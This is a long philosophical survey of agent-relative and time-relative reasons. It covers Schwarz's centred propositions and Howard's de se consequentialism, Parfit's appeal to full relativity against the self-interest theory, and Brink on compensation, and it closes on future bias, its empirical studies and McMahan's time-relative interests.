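The truth of an ordinary proposition, such as "Alfred breaks a promise on Monday", depends only on how the world is, so it is the same for everyone. The truth of a *centred proposition*, such as "I am breaking a promise", also depends on the person and the time. It could be true for Alfred on Monday, false for Alfred on Thursday and false for Sita on both days. We can represent it as the set of all triples consisting of a world, a time and a person who is breaking a promise at that time in that world.

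In an example of Schwarz's, Alice has promised Bob a dance, but Bob has promised not to dance with her. If we evaluate the ordinary state of affairs in which they dance, we will call it right relative to Alice and wrong relative to Bob. If we instead evaluate centred propositions, we can say that "I am keeping my promise" is better than "I am breaking my promise" for everyone. When they dance, the better proposition is true of Alice and the worse one is true of Bob.

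We can redescribe the promise example in the same way. Suppose "I am breaking no promises today" is better than "I am breaking one", which is better than "I am breaking two", and so on. For Alfred on Monday, X means breaking one promise today and Y means breaking none, so Y is better. For Alfred on Thursday, X means breaking none and Y means breaking two, so X is better. This one ranking generates every entry in the right-hand column of the table.

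In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard develops a related idea into a theory he calls *de se consequentialism*. To think of yourself "de se" is to think of yourself as yourself, rather than as someone who happens to be you. In his example, you are about to win a month's groceries when you learn that only one prize is left, and that it will go either to you or to the woman in the next queue. She looks as if she needs it more, so you judge it better that she win. Then you realize that you have been looking in a mirror. Her winning and your winning were the same outcome, but you thought of it in two ways and could reasonably value it differently under each.

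Howard applies this to Schroeder's would-be murderers, Hans, Franz and Jens. Each can prevent the other two from murdering only by murdering someone himself. Write H for the outcome in which only Hans murders, H&F for the one in which Hans and Franz do, and so on. If there is a single ranking of ordinary outcomes, four plausible claims lead to a contradiction:

- H is better than H&F, because fewer murders are better.
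- H&F is better than J, because Jens must not murder to prevent the other two murders.
- J is better than J&F, because fewer murders are better.
- J&F is better than H, because Hans must not murder to prevent the other two murders.

Together these imply that H is better than itself. Most consequentialists who want to forbid all three murders therefore use separate rankings. Howard instead replaces H, when Hans is deciding, with the outcome that Hans would describe as "I murder someone". On his view, only Hans can have this outcome in mind, because only Hans can think of Hans as "I". Jens and Franz have first-personal outcomes of their own. We can rank all three below every outcome in which two *other* people murder, and the ranking is not circular because no two men share a first-personal outcome. Howard says this shows only that the ranking is consistent, and that it still has to be justified.

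Howard's version differs from Schwarz's when people are confused about themselves. Suppose Franz learns that the doctor on duty is about to give a patient a fatal injection, but has forgotten that he is the doctor on duty. On Howard's account, Franz is considering an outcome in which somebody else kills, so the special badness of killing someone oneself doesn't apply. On Schwarz's, "I am killing someone" will be true of Franz whether or not he realizes it. So Howard's version seems better for deciding what is reasonable for Franz to do given his beliefs, and Schwarz's for what he ought to do given the facts.

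### Comparing the two designs

Schwarz's complaint about universality is only partly fair. A theory with separate rankings can still require the same thing of everyone if a general rule, such as "relative to each person, her own killings are the worst", produces the rankings. Regan points out that Sen's formalism doesn't guarantee such a rule. A theory might require Jones to value wilderness and Smith to value energy-intensive activities, for no reason. But a single ranking of centred propositions doesn't rule this out either, since it could rank "I am Jones, and there is plenty of wilderness" highly. Both approaches need the added condition that names don't matter in themselves.

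A single ranking does contain more information than separate ones. Separate rankings settle how X compares with Y for Alfred and for Sita, but not how Alfred's position in X compares with Sita's position in Y. This usually makes no difference, because nobody gets to choose whom to be, but it can matter when people don't know their own position. Suppose Alfred wakes up after an illness and can't tell whether it is Monday or Thursday. He has promised one piece of work for Monday and two for Thursday, and has time either for Monday's work or for Thursday's. If he does Thursday's work and it is Monday, he breaks one promise today. If he does Monday's work and it is Thursday, he breaks two. Each day's ranking favours that day's work. If the two days are equally likely, he should do Thursday's work, because breaking two promises today is worse than breaking one. Only a single ranking includes this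 comparison between different days.

Howard's theory still faces a version of Regan's question about why Jones should act on his own ranking, even though it has only one ranking and calls it neutral. We can ask why it should matter so much to Franz that *he* is not a murderer, when he could instead ensure that there are fewer murderers.

In Dreier's case, each of two worlds, A and B, is better than the other relative to itself. Separate rankings can express this, but a single ranking of triples can't. To compare X with Y for Alfred on Monday, we keep the person and the time fixed and vary the world. In Dreier's case, we would have to keep the world fixed as the standpoint we judge from, and also vary it as the thing we judge. A single ranking must put A above B, B above A, or the two level, so it can't express both judgments. This is a small loss, since relativity to worlds can't guide a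 choice anyway.

The choice between the designs therefore depends mostly on what we want to describe. Separate rankings are more convenient for disagreements such as the one between Sita and the boy's father, and a single ranking is better when someone is unsure who she is or what time it is. Both designs need slots for the person judging and the time, but the cases so far give no good reason to add one for place. A slot for the world may help explain how people should feel about what they have already done.

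## Whether a theory must treat persons and times alike

Some theories make reasons relative to the agent but not to the time. Egoism, the best-known example, gives Ann the same aim every day, which is that Ann's life go as well as possible. Parfit thinks such theories are unstable, because anyone who lets reasons depend on who is acting must also let them depend on when. If he is right, his argument also bears on Raskolnikov's case, since the rule to minimize one's own killings is relative to the agent but not to the time. Hammerton notes that Louise and Johnson have used Parfit's argument to support the stricter rule.

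The idea goes back to Henry Sidgwick, whose *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) compares egoism with utilitarianism. An egoist can ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, as utilitarianism requires. Sidgwick saw that someone could likewise ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later.

Parfit finds two arguments in this passage. One relies on David Hume's view that a person is only a series of connected experiences, which makes it puzzling why one part of the series should care about another. The other does not depend on any view about what persons are. The egoist refuses to be impartial between people, and someone could refuse on similar grounds to be impartial between times.

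An egoist who can't answer Sidgwick's question could become impartial about both persons and times, or about neither. Nagel argued for the first in 1970, and Parfit develops the second.

### Nagel on timeless reasons

Suppose it is March, and Ann will start a job in June that requires Portuguese. She has no wish to learn the language and doesn't yet care how the job will go. If only her present desires give her reasons, she has no reason to start learning, and if she dislikes the sight of her dictionary, she even has a reason to throw it away, though she knows she will need another in June. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, lists results of this kind among Nagel's objections to the view that reasons come from desires.

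Nagel concludes in *The Possibility of Altruism* that reasons are timeless, so if there will be a reason to bring something about, there is already a reason to promote it. He thinks someone who ignores her future reasons fails to see the present as just one time among others. Likewise, he thinks someone who ignores other people's reasons fails to see herself as just one person among others. If Ben has a reason to relieve his pain, then Ann has a reason to relieve it too. On this view, all reasons are neutral with respect to both persons and times.

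Nagel later gave up the conclusion about persons and accepted that some reasons are agent-relative. *The Possibility of Altruism* does seem to leave a gap here. Sita can hope that the rescue boat reaches her daughter because she is her daughter, while thinking that the boy on the other roof is just as real. *Revisiting Nagel on altruism* (2005) goes further and claims that any argument of this kind for altruism must fail.

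The case for timeless reasons can also be disputed. MacIntosh defends the view that reasons come from desires by arguing that a rational person's present and future desires can't conflict as badly as Nagel supposes. If Ann wants something, she usually has a reason to go on wanting it, because the desire will move her to pursue it. She should drop the desire only if dropping it would serve that same desire, as when a man who wants to be attractive becomes more so by ceasing to care about it. Although this may be true of a perfectly rational person, most people's desires change because they grow older or meet someone new, so they can still face the conflicts that worried Nagel.

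Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, takes a middle position on whether future reasons give us present ones. He thinks they sometimes do, depending on how far we are justified in keeping our attitudes to the future stable. His example is a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff and doesn't care that a fall could leave him in a wheelchair for life. David Sobel holds that the hiker has a reason to be careful, because anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to make it easier to get. One of Sobel's grounds is that the hiker and the man in the wheelchair would be the same person. Shemmer replies that a person's birthday in ten years will be their own, but that gives them no reason to celebrate it today.

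The reply about birthdays shows that Sobel needs a further premise, but not that the hiker may ignore the risk, since a fall would harm him and an uncelebrated birthday in ten years would not.

### Three theories and one choice

Parfit compares three theories about what people have most reason to do:

- *Neutral morality:* each person should do what makes things go best for everyone, over all time.
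- *The self-interest theory:* each person should do what would be best for herself over her whole life.
- *The present-aim theory:* each person should do what would best fulfil the desires she has at the time of acting.

The present-aim theory has several versions. On the instrumental version, any desire can give someone a reason. Parfit prefers a critical version, on which some desires are irrational and give no reasons, and others may be rationally required.

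Suppose Ann has saved enough money to do one of three things. Her lifetime welfare, shown in the third column, already includes whatever she gains from getting what she wants.

| Option | Strength of Ann's present desire | Ann's lifetime welfare | Everyone else's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finish her mural | 9 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| train as an accountant | 4 | 55 | 100 | 155 |
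| pay for a neighbour's operation | 6 | 35 | 130 | 165 |

According to neutral morality, Ann should pay for the operation, because that produces the most welfare. According to the self-interest theory, she should train as an accountant. According to the present-aim theory, she should finish the mural, as long as her desire to do so isn't irrational.

Now suppose Ann puts off the decision for a year, by which time she has lost interest in the mural and most wants a secure income. The present-aim theory now favours accountancy, while the other two theories give the same answers as before. We can see why by putting all three into the notation for rules:

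(x)(t)(x should at t go as far as x can towards making it true that [people's lives in general go as well as possible])

(x)(t)(x should at t go as far as x can towards making it true that [x's life goes as well as possible])

(x)(t)(x should at t go as far as x can towards making it true that [what x wants at t comes about])

Neutral morality has neither x nor t in the brackets, the self-interest theory has only x, and the present-aim theory has both. Parfit calls the self-interest theory *incompletely relative* and the present-aim theory *fully relative*.

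The present-aim theory differs from the view that people should care only about how things go for them at the present moment. Parfit calls that view the Egoism of the Present and thinks it is absurd. Suppose that someone in agony can either wait one minute for it to end for ever, or press a button that stops it at once but brings it back within minutes for another fifty years. If only her present state of mind matters, she should press the button. The present-aim theory doesn't imply this, because what she wants *now* may well include not suffering for fifty years. The critical version might even rationally require her to care equally about every part of her life, as long as it lets her care more about something else, such as her mural.

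### The appeal to full relativity

Parfit's argument against the self-interest theory has three premises:

1. Someone deciding what to do asks "What should I do now?", and "I" refers to a particular person in the same way that "now" refers to a particular time.
2. Because of this analogy, a theory should treat persons and times alike.
3. The self-interest theory lets Ann give special weight to herself, but not to the time at which she acts.

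He concludes that we should reject the self-interest theory. Neutral morality survives because it gives no special weight to the agent or the time, and the present-aim theory survives because it allows special weight for both.

Parfit applies the argument by adding "now" to a claim that contains the word "I". A self-interest theorist must accept the claim "I can rationally ignore desires that are not mine." If she thinks that welfare consists in fulfilled desires, she must reject the matching claim, "I can rationally now ignore desires that are not mine *now*," because she thinks that her future desires count as much as her present ones.

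The same problem affects a natural objection to people who care less about their further future. Parfit, in *Rationality and Time*, imagines a man called Proximus who often postpones a pain even though he knows this will make it much worse. The obvious criticism is that a pain hurts no less for coming later. But a pain also hurts no less for being somebody else's, so a self-interest theorist who makes this criticism undermines her own view. She can insist that it matters who feels a pain but not when they feel it, though she then has to give Proximus a reason for treating the two differently.

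Parfit distinguishes the claim that reasons *can* be relative to times from the stronger claim that agent-relative reasons *must* be. The weaker claim is enough to answer someone who defends the self-interest theory by saying, as Nagel did, that the force of a reason extends over time. Parfit supports it with Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the self-interest theory requires him to give his present and future desires equal weight, he must give values he now thinks worthless as much weight as those he thinks justified. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational, and that the man must give priority to his present values.

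The example doesn't show that the reasons themselves change with time. Everyone has to act on their present beliefs, including a utilitarian who expects to become a Kantian, and Parfit says he is discussing what it is rational to do *given one's beliefs*.

In a better example, a man spends fifty years wanting to help save Venice and paying into a fund for it, then loses interest. If past desires count as much as present ones, and strong, long-lasting desires count for more, it may be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he will never care about the city again. A self-interest theorist might avoid this conclusion by saying that the man can ignore those desires because they are past. But then she must give up the claim that the timing of a desire never matters. A self-interest theorist who thinks that welfare consists in happiness can let him stop paying without discussing his past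 desires.

### Compensation

*Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink 2010) offers a reason to treat persons and times differently. Suppose Ann can give up 3 units of welfare today to produce 5 next year. If she receives the 5 units, they compensate her for the loss and she ends up 2 ahead. If Ben receives them, she is 3 behind unless he does something for her in return. Compensation is automatic within a life, because the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit, but it is not automatic between lives, as Nozick said in criticizing utilitarianism. Brink thinks this explains why the self-interest theory can be neutral about times without being neutral about persons.

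The obvious objection is that Ann-today bears the loss while Ann-next-year receives the gain. Parfit (1986), in *Comments*, presses a version of this objection. He argues that if a person's continued existence consists only in psychological and physical connections, as he believes, then compensation between moments of one life is as problematic as compensation between people.

Brink replies that it makes little sense to ask whether Ann-today gets compensation. If Ann-today exists only for an instant, she can't act or receive the benefits of anything done earlier. If she is a longer stretch of Ann's life, we have to say which one. Today belongs to this week, this year and this decade, and next year's gain falls within the decade but not the week. Brink compares these stretches to the overlapping strands of a rope. We can pick out the strands, but the rope is more salient than any of them,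 just as the person is more salient than any stretch of her life. He adds that even if the objection succeeded, the analogy with separate people would suggest equal concern for each part of a life, perhaps with special attention to the worst parts, rather than concern only for the present.

A reader commenting on the blog post *Incompletely Relative Rationality* (2005) defends egoism more simply: "I will be my future self, given time. I won't ever be you." The blogger replies that this only repeats that one difference is between times and the other between people. Brink does better by identifying a consequence of that difference, which is that within one life the person who loses also gains. Someone who already doubts that Ann should care about her whole life may still ask why this matters. But premise 2 assumes that there is no relevant difference between persons and times, and this is a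 plausible candidate for one.

The argument is less effective as a defence of the self-interest theory. According to presentism, Brink's fully relative rival, people have reason to promote only their own present *interests*. That is close to what Parfit calls the Egoism of the Present. The present-aim theory is about what people *want*, and Ann wants to finish her mural more than she wants a better life. She already knows that if she trained as an accountant, her later gains would more than make up for her present losses. So Brink has explained why Ann should consider her whole life if she is pursuing her own welfare, but not why her own welfare should be her supreme aim.

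### How much the analogy can support

Parfit admits that the analogy between "I" and "now" is only formal, and that particular times do not resemble particular people. Hammerton asks why the analogy should then matter so much. Every decision has both an agent and a time, but if we have independent reasons to think that morality is relative to one and neutral about the other, he sees no reason to reject that combination.

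A utilitarian also asks, "What should I do now?" She has to decide as herself, at a particular time, but her answer gives no special weight to herself or to that time. So the wording of the question doesn't settle what the answer should depend on. Someone could ask the same question and give special weight to only one of the two.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, makes a similar point about the burden of proof. Parfit thinks pain matters in a way that some other sensations, such as the smell of eucalyptus, do not, and he gives no argument because it seems obvious. Adams doesn't see why self-interest theorists should need a special argument for thinking that differences between people matter in a way that differences between times do not. He still rejects their theory, because he accepts a much simpler argument of Parfit's. Suppose someone chooses a painful death to save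 several strangers, knowing she could otherwise have lived happily and without remorse. Her concern for the strangers seems no less rational than concern for herself. If so, the self-interest theory wrongly implies that her choice is irrational, whether or not a theory must treat times like persons.

Hammerton also points out that "I" and "now" are not the only words of this kind. We could ask, "What should I do now, here, in the actual world?" If the analogy means that a theory must treat persons and times alike, then it seems the theory must treat places and worlds the same way. It would then have to be relative to all four or to none, and Hammerton finds relativity to places deeply counterintuitive.

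Parfit had already considered adding "here", and he says we don't need to, because a person can't be in two places at once. So a defender of the argument can say that relativity to agents and times already brings in places, without any strange new verdicts. A similar answer may be available for worlds, since relativity to them can't guide a choice anyway.

But "here" resembles "I" as closely as "now" does, and Parfit leaves it out because each person is in only one place at a time. If that fact about people can justify treating "here" differently, perhaps another can justify treating "now" differently. One such fact is that the same person who makes a sacrifice can later benefit from it.

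Hammerton also warns against using the appeal to full relativity to defend the stricter rule against killing. The main support for constraints is that they match common sense, but he thinks a fully relative morality conflicts with common sense in several places. He argues that if the appeal succeeds, it should push us towards neutral theories, which at least have other arguments in their favour.

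### Duties that last through time

One of those conflicts comes from the same-patient rule, under which Alfred should break one promise to Marvin to keep five others to him. In *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, Hammerton concludes from this counterexample that we can't reject egoism merely because it is agent-relative and time-neutral.

The counterexample still seems to work even though he later stopped calling such rules "patient-relative", because it depends only on how the rule treats agents and times. This is an inference, since he doesn't discuss it directly, but his 2020 chapter still cites the earlier paper for conflicts between full relativity and common sense.

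The counterexample may not be decisive. An alternative rule is that each agent must, at each time, treat whoever has a promise due then as that person would want. If all six promises are to Marvin, he would want Alfred to start on tomorrow's work. If the other five are to other people, Marvin would presumably want his report. This rule gives both of the verdicts that Hammerton wants, but it is relative to times as well as agents, because the person whose wishes Alfred must follow can change from day to day. The rule would need some way to handle several promises that fall due together, but it shows that someone can accept the verdicts about Marvin without accepting an incompletely relative rule.

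Parental duties are a harder case for Parfit. He claims that agent-relative moralities treat "I" and "now" alike, but a duty to care for one's children doesn't mention the present. He replies that Sita's son can't exist without being her son, so adding "now" to "the children who are yours" would make no difference. When a relation can end, he says, the duty does include "now". For example, a doctor has special obligations to her present patients, but not to former patients who have moved to another doctor.

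Suppose Sita can take a job abroad for three months and then spend two years at home with her son. A duty to care for him as well as possible *over time* might favour going, while a duty to care for him as well as possible *now* would require her to stay. Many people would accept her going if he would be better off overall. On their view, her ultimate aim is the same every day but differs from the aims of other children's parents. This ordinary duty is therefore incompletely relative, because it is relative to the person but not to the time.

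Parfit's explanation also creates a problem for his argument against the self-interest theory. If Sita's duty needs no "now" because her son is always her son, then Ann's concern for herself should need no "now" either, because Ann is always Ann. Parfit could answer that psychological connections are what matter, and that those between Ann today and Ann in forty years may be weak. But that answer relies on a view about what persons are, and the appeal to full relativity was supposed to work without one.

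### Persons made of shorter-lived agents

Many philosophers believe that people extend through time much as they extend through space. On this view, called *perdurantism*, Ann has a part that exists only in March and another that exists only in June, just as she has a left hand and a right hand. In *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, Dietz (2018) asks whether some of these parts might be agents, with reasons of their own.

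Dietz imagines an exact duplicate of Ann who appears, lives through five years just like five years of Ann's life, and then vanishes. The duplicate would clearly be an agent. But the part of Ann that exists for those five years is the same in itself, except that it belongs to something longer. Dietz also thinks we sometimes find it natural to treat stages of a life as different agents. If Ann travelled back in time and met her younger self, the two could play a two-player card game.

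He borrows another example from Parfit. A young Russian nobleman signs a document that will give away the land he is due to inherit. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, even if he later asks her to. Years later, his ideals have faded and he asks for her consent. She might reasonably think that the man now asking can't release her from a promise she made to the young man he used to be.

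If temporal parts are agents, part of Parfit's conclusion may follow without any analogy between "I" and "now". Ann's March part and her June part are different agents, so even a theory that is relative only to agents can give them different aims. Suppose again that Ann can give up 3 units of welfare today for 5 next year. Ann gains 2 overall, but the part of her that exists only this year loses 3. If agents have special reasons to care about their own welfare, that part has less reason than Ann does to make the sacrifice. Dietz thinks we have grounds to accept this result, though he recognizes that it departs far from ordinary ethics.

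It also makes it hard to say what anyone should do. When Ann wonders whether to make the sacrifice, her longer-lived and shorter-lived parts all have the same thought. As Eric Olson has argued, she seems to have no way to tell which of them she is. If the right answer differs between them, she can't find a single answer to "What should I do now?" This is close to Brink's complaint that the stretches of a life overlap too much to say which needs compensation.

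One possible solution, which Dietz takes from Parfit, is that an agent's reasons to care about a future benefit depend only on the agent's degree of psychological connection to whoever receives it, not on whether the recipient is the same agent. Ann and her present parts have the same thoughts and feelings now, so they are equally connected to the recipient and have the same reasons to care about the benefit.

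Dietz suggests that if we keep the view that persons and their parts have different reasons, it might explain why people care more about the near future. More of the parts that make up Ann today will still exist tomorrow than will exist next year, so taken together they have stronger reasons to make sacrifices for tomorrow than for next year. But he notes that if time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many of these parts will survive until next year and infinitely many will not, and we may be unable to say that either group is larger.

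## Whether benefits count differently depending on when they fall

Caring more about tomorrow than about next year is a *bias toward the near*. Proximus, who postpones a pain although the delay makes it much worse, has an extreme form of it. Many people also have a *bias toward the future*. Hare (2013), in *Time*, defines a person as future-biased if, other things being equal, she prefers bad things to be in the past and good things to be in the future. Someone can have one bias without the other. A person who dreads a toothache in ten years as much as one tomorrow, but hardly minds the one she had yesterday, is biased only toward the future.

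The alternative to both is *temporal neutrality*. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* describes this as the view that the timing of a benefit matters only if it affects how good the person's life is as a whole. A neutral person can still give less weight to a distant pleasure because she may not live to enjoy it. She can also prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse.

*The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Events* (Greene, Holcombe and colleagues, 2021) describes a traditional "hybrid view" that bias toward the near is irrational but bias toward the future is permissible or even obligatory. "Time neutralists" reject both biases. Much of this debate is about one of Parfit's cases.

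### The past and future operations

Ann is in hospital for a painful operation that surgeons can't perform under anaesthetic. Afterwards, they give patients a drug that makes them forget it. She wakes up unable to remember whether she has had the operation. A nurse tells her that she either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Many people in Ann's position would hope that they had already had the ten-hour operation.

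Ann's hope depends on the day. Suppose the long operation would be on Monday and the short one on Wednesday. On Sunday, she prefers the short one. On Tuesday, she hopes that she has already had the long one. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* predicts that on Thursday, when either operation would be over, she will prefer the short one again. She compares the same two possible histories each day, so her ranking is relative to time in the strong sense.

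*Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* treats this instability as a sign of irrationality and compares it to temptation. A man judges in advance that an indulgence isn't worth it, changes his mind when it is within reach, and regrets it afterwards. His calmer judgements before and after are a reason to distrust the one in between. But the tempted man's change of mind leaves him worse off, while Ann's hope on Tuesday can't affect what happened on Monday.

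The drug removes Ann's memory of past pain, but nothing removes her dread of future pain, so she may prefer the ten hours partly to avoid the dread. If she could also take a drug that prevented dread, it is less clear that she would still prefer them.

### Bets that cancel out

The instability would matter more if it led people to make bad choices. In 2011, Tom Dougherty argued that it does when a future-biased person is also cautious about risk. According to his summary in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015), such a person will accept a series of insurance deals that leaves her poorer and no better off in any respect.

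Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Doctors toss a coin to choose between two courses of surgery for Ann, and don't tell her the result:

- Early course: five hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday.
- Late course: three hours of pain on Thursday.

On Monday, the early course is the worse prospect for Ann, with six hours of pain to the late course's three. Cautious people will pay a little to make their worst prospect less bad, as they do when they insure their houses. Ann is cautious, so she accepts a bet that pays her $100 if she is on the early course and costs her $101 if she is on the late one. By Wednesday, the early course has one hour of pain left and the late course has three. Ann can't remember whether she had surgery on Tuesday, so she still doesn't know which course she is on. If she ignores past pain, the late course is now the worse prospect, so she accepts another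 bet, which pays $100 if she is on the late course and costs $101 if she is on the early one. Together, the bets lose her $1 whichever course she is on.

A cautious person without the bias would refuse the Wednesday bet, because she would still think the early course was worse. Since caution seems reasonable, Dougherty blames the bias. Ann could avoid the certain loss by foreseeing the Wednesday bet and refusing the Monday one. But that would leave her with only the Wednesday bet, and on Monday she thinks that bet makes her prospects riskier.

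Some people do choose in this self-defeating way. Caruso, Latham and Miller, in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, cite a 2023 study that found that about a quarter of people are both risk-averse and future-biased, and that these people make a series of choices that leaves them worse off at some time and never better off.

Dougherty's 2015 argument, which doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, uses the example of Victoria, who values five minutes of past pleasure as much as one minute of future pleasure. She goes to a restaurant that asks diners to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Beforehand, she looks forward to 50 minutes of pleasure and intends to pay $50. Afterwards, those 50 minutes are worth only ten future minutes to her, so she leaves $10. Dougherty thinks she should have a settled view of what the meal is worth. But if she values a minute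 of pleasure at $1 whether it is past or future, consistency requires her to be indifferent between a past minute and a future one, and she is no longer future-biased.

One could agree that Victoria should pay $50 without accepting the last step. Perhaps what she pays should depend on how much she enjoyed the meal, and she can still wish it were ahead of her. Dougherty would have to show that a fair payment must match her present preferences.

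### Why past pain might matter less

A defender of future bias still has to explain why Ann should care less about past pain. One explanation is that time really passes, so past pain is over. Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, argues that this doesn't fit people's attitudes. If you were going to travel back to 1350 tomorrow and suffer ten hours of agony when you arrived, you would presumably dread it, even though the agony would be centuries in the past. People's attitudes seem to depend on whether the pain comes later in their own lives.

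Karhu therefore looks at the relation that gives someone a self-interested reason to care about herself at other times. He suggests that it holds more strongly towards her future self than towards her past self. His main argument uses a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a different body. Karhu calls the original man Wholly and the two resulting people Lefty and Righty. Both remember Wholly's life and have his character. The argument goes as follows:

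1. Wholly has as much self-interested reason to care about Lefty, and about Righty, as he would about an ordinary future self.
2. If one person has this full reason to care about another, he should give the other's self-interested concerns about as much weight as the other should.
3. If the relation were symmetrical, Lefty would have full reason to care about Wholly. He should then care about Righty's pain about as much as his own.

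Since Lefty clearly has no such self-interested reason to care about Righty, Karhu concludes that the relation is not symmetrical.

A critic could reply that concern can extend to the past or the future along a life, but not back to a fork and then forward along the other branch. This reply would need an exception to the second premise, but ordinary lives have no forks, so past and future could still matter equally in all of them.

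Karhu's simplest version also gives past experiences no self-interested weight, but research he cites finds that most people give past pleasures some weight. He allows that the relation to one's past might be weaker rather than absent. His account has the advantage of not implying any bias about when other people's pain occurs. Ann's special relation to herself differs between tomorrow and yesterday, but she has no such relation to Ben at any time.

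### Pain that someone else has had

Parfit imagines being an exile who learns that his dying mother will suffer terribly for months. The next day he hears that the message was wrong about the timing and she has already suffered and died. Parfit thinks he would feel no relief. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* has a similar case about a daughter in a remote village. But in both cases the news that the pain is over comes with news of the loved one's death, which could easily prevent any relief.

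Caspar Hare's *A Puzzle About Other-Directed Time Bias* (2008) avoids this problem. Suppose it is the 28th, and your daughter either had a painful operation on the 27th or will have a merely unpleasant one on the 29th. In a passage that Futility Closet's *The Nearby Daughter* (2021) quotes, Hare says that most people he asks prefer the unpleasant operation on the 29th if she is far away, but the painful one on the 27th if she is nearby.

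These preferences are hard to combine. Distance alone doesn't make an operation better or worse for your daughter, so it seems you should be indifferent about where she has it. But then your preferences go round in a circle:

- The painful past operation nearby is better than the unpleasant future one nearby.
- The unpleasant future operation nearby is as good as the same operation far away.
- The unpleasant future operation far away is better than the painful past one far away.
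- The painful past operation far away is as good as the same operation nearby.

Dougherty reports that Hare resolves the puzzle by being future-biased about other people wherever they are. Karhu suggests that the faraway version may be the better guide to our own view, because when someone is close by, we tend to want whatever we think she wants.

Someone who wants to help the daughter shares her present, so the choice is between considering her life from that point in time and considering it as a whole. It is good news from the first standpoint that she has already had the painful operation, but bad news from the second, because her life contains more suffering. The choice of standpoint usually makes no difference to what the helper should do, because a helper can normally affect only future pain, and less of it is better from both standpoints. But it can make a difference when a helper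 has to choose between people.

Karhu imagines that Amy had five hours of pain yesterday and Betty will have four hours of pain later today. Each will have another five hours tomorrow. A single dose of a drug can spare one of them an hour of tomorrow's pain. Counting all the pain, Amy has ten hours and Betty nine, but counting only future pain, Amy has five and Betty nine. If the drug should go to whoever is worse off, Amy should get it on the first count and Betty on the second. Karhu suspects that almost everyone would choose Amy. This seems right if the aim is to share the suffering fairly, since yesterday's pain was part of Amy's share. But one could accept this and still be glad, for Amy's sake, that yesterday's pain is over.

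Bias toward the near also affects how people should treat others. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung argues that people with this bias must put strangers' present interests ahead of their own distant-future ones. For example, suppose Ann gives a benefit to herself in forty years a tenth of the weight she gives the same benefit today, and that she may count her own present interests for at most five times as much as a stranger's. Then the same benefit to a stranger today gets at least a fifth of the weight of a present benefit to Ann, while her distant benefit gets only a tenth. Someone without the bias can avoid this conclusion by giving her distant future full weight.

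### What experiments have found

Philosophers long assumed that people are future-biased about their own pleasures and pains but neutral about other people's. An influential 2008 study by Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson, which asked people to decide on fair pay for boring work, seemed to confirm this. *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) reports that participants gave themselves 60% more for future work than for past work, but gave other people the same for both. However, a later team failed to replicate the result, and the 2008 study itself found that people awarded an accident victim 42% more if her suffering was in the future.

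Other researchers have asked about preferences directly. *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future* found no general difference between preferences about oneself and about others. In one of its stories, an astronaut's meal, either his favourite or the one he most dislikes, was served yesterday or will be served tomorrow. Participants may have imagined being the astronaut, because he has a name and tastes of his own.

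*Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* used the same stories with 341 participants but had them move a slider between a preference for yesterday and a preference for tomorrow, instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. The researchers combined the answers with earlier data and again found no effect of whether the story was about the participant or someone else. But the average participant now preferred *bad* events to be in the future. The researchers suggest that the slider made people feel they were choosing when the event would happen, and that a future event might still turn out less bad.

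Caruso and colleagues compared preferences about oneself, a best friend and a stranger. They recruited 1,507 people online and kept the 834 who passed all the attention and comprehension checks. Participants read about an implanted device that releases a drug, causing one day of either pain or pleasure. They said whether they would prefer to learn that this happened two days ago or will happen in two days. Beforehand, some had done simple sums, while others had vividly imagined the person visiting a doctor. These are the results for pain:

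| Whose pain | Task beforehand | Preferred it in the past | Preferred it in the future | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own | sums | 51.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| best friend's | sums | 39.1% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| stranger's | sums | 37.8% | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| own | imagining | 37.7% | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| best friend's | imagining | 44.6% | 32.3% | 23.1% |
| stranger's | imagining | 23.2% | 26.1% | 50.7% |

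The researchers found no significant differences in future bias between self, friend and stranger after correcting for the number of comparisons. But each row represents only 61 to 74 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Across all the groups, including those asked about pleasure, 39% were future-biased about themselves, 35% about a friend and 30% about a stranger. These figures fit a small decline, but not the sharp contrast that philosophers expected. Strikingly, fewer than half of the participants were future-biased even about themselves.

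The bias also seems to depend on what people can control. Latham and colleagues (*Future bias in action*, 2020) surveyed 1,462 people and found significantly less future bias when participants imagined they could affect their own past experiences. Perhaps people discount past pain partly because they usually can't affect it, which would help explain the bias without showing that past pain matters less.

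### Time-relative interests

A distant benefit might also count for less because the person who receives it may have changed a great deal by then. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, starts from the same brain-division case as Karhu. Like Parfit, he concludes that Ann's self-interested concern for a future person should depend on how strongly she is connected to that person, not on whether that person will be Ann. For McMahan, the connections include memories, lasting desires and character traits, and the same brain's continued capacity for consciousness.

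On McMahan's account, the strength of Ann's interest at time t in a later benefit depends on two things:

- how large the benefit will be when she gets it
- how strongly Ann at t is connected to herself at that later time

He gives no formula, but suppose we multiply the size of the benefit by the strength of the connection. If Ann will get 10 units next year and the strength is 0.9, her present interest in that benefit is 9. If she will get 15 units in forty years and the strength is 0.4, her present interest is 6.

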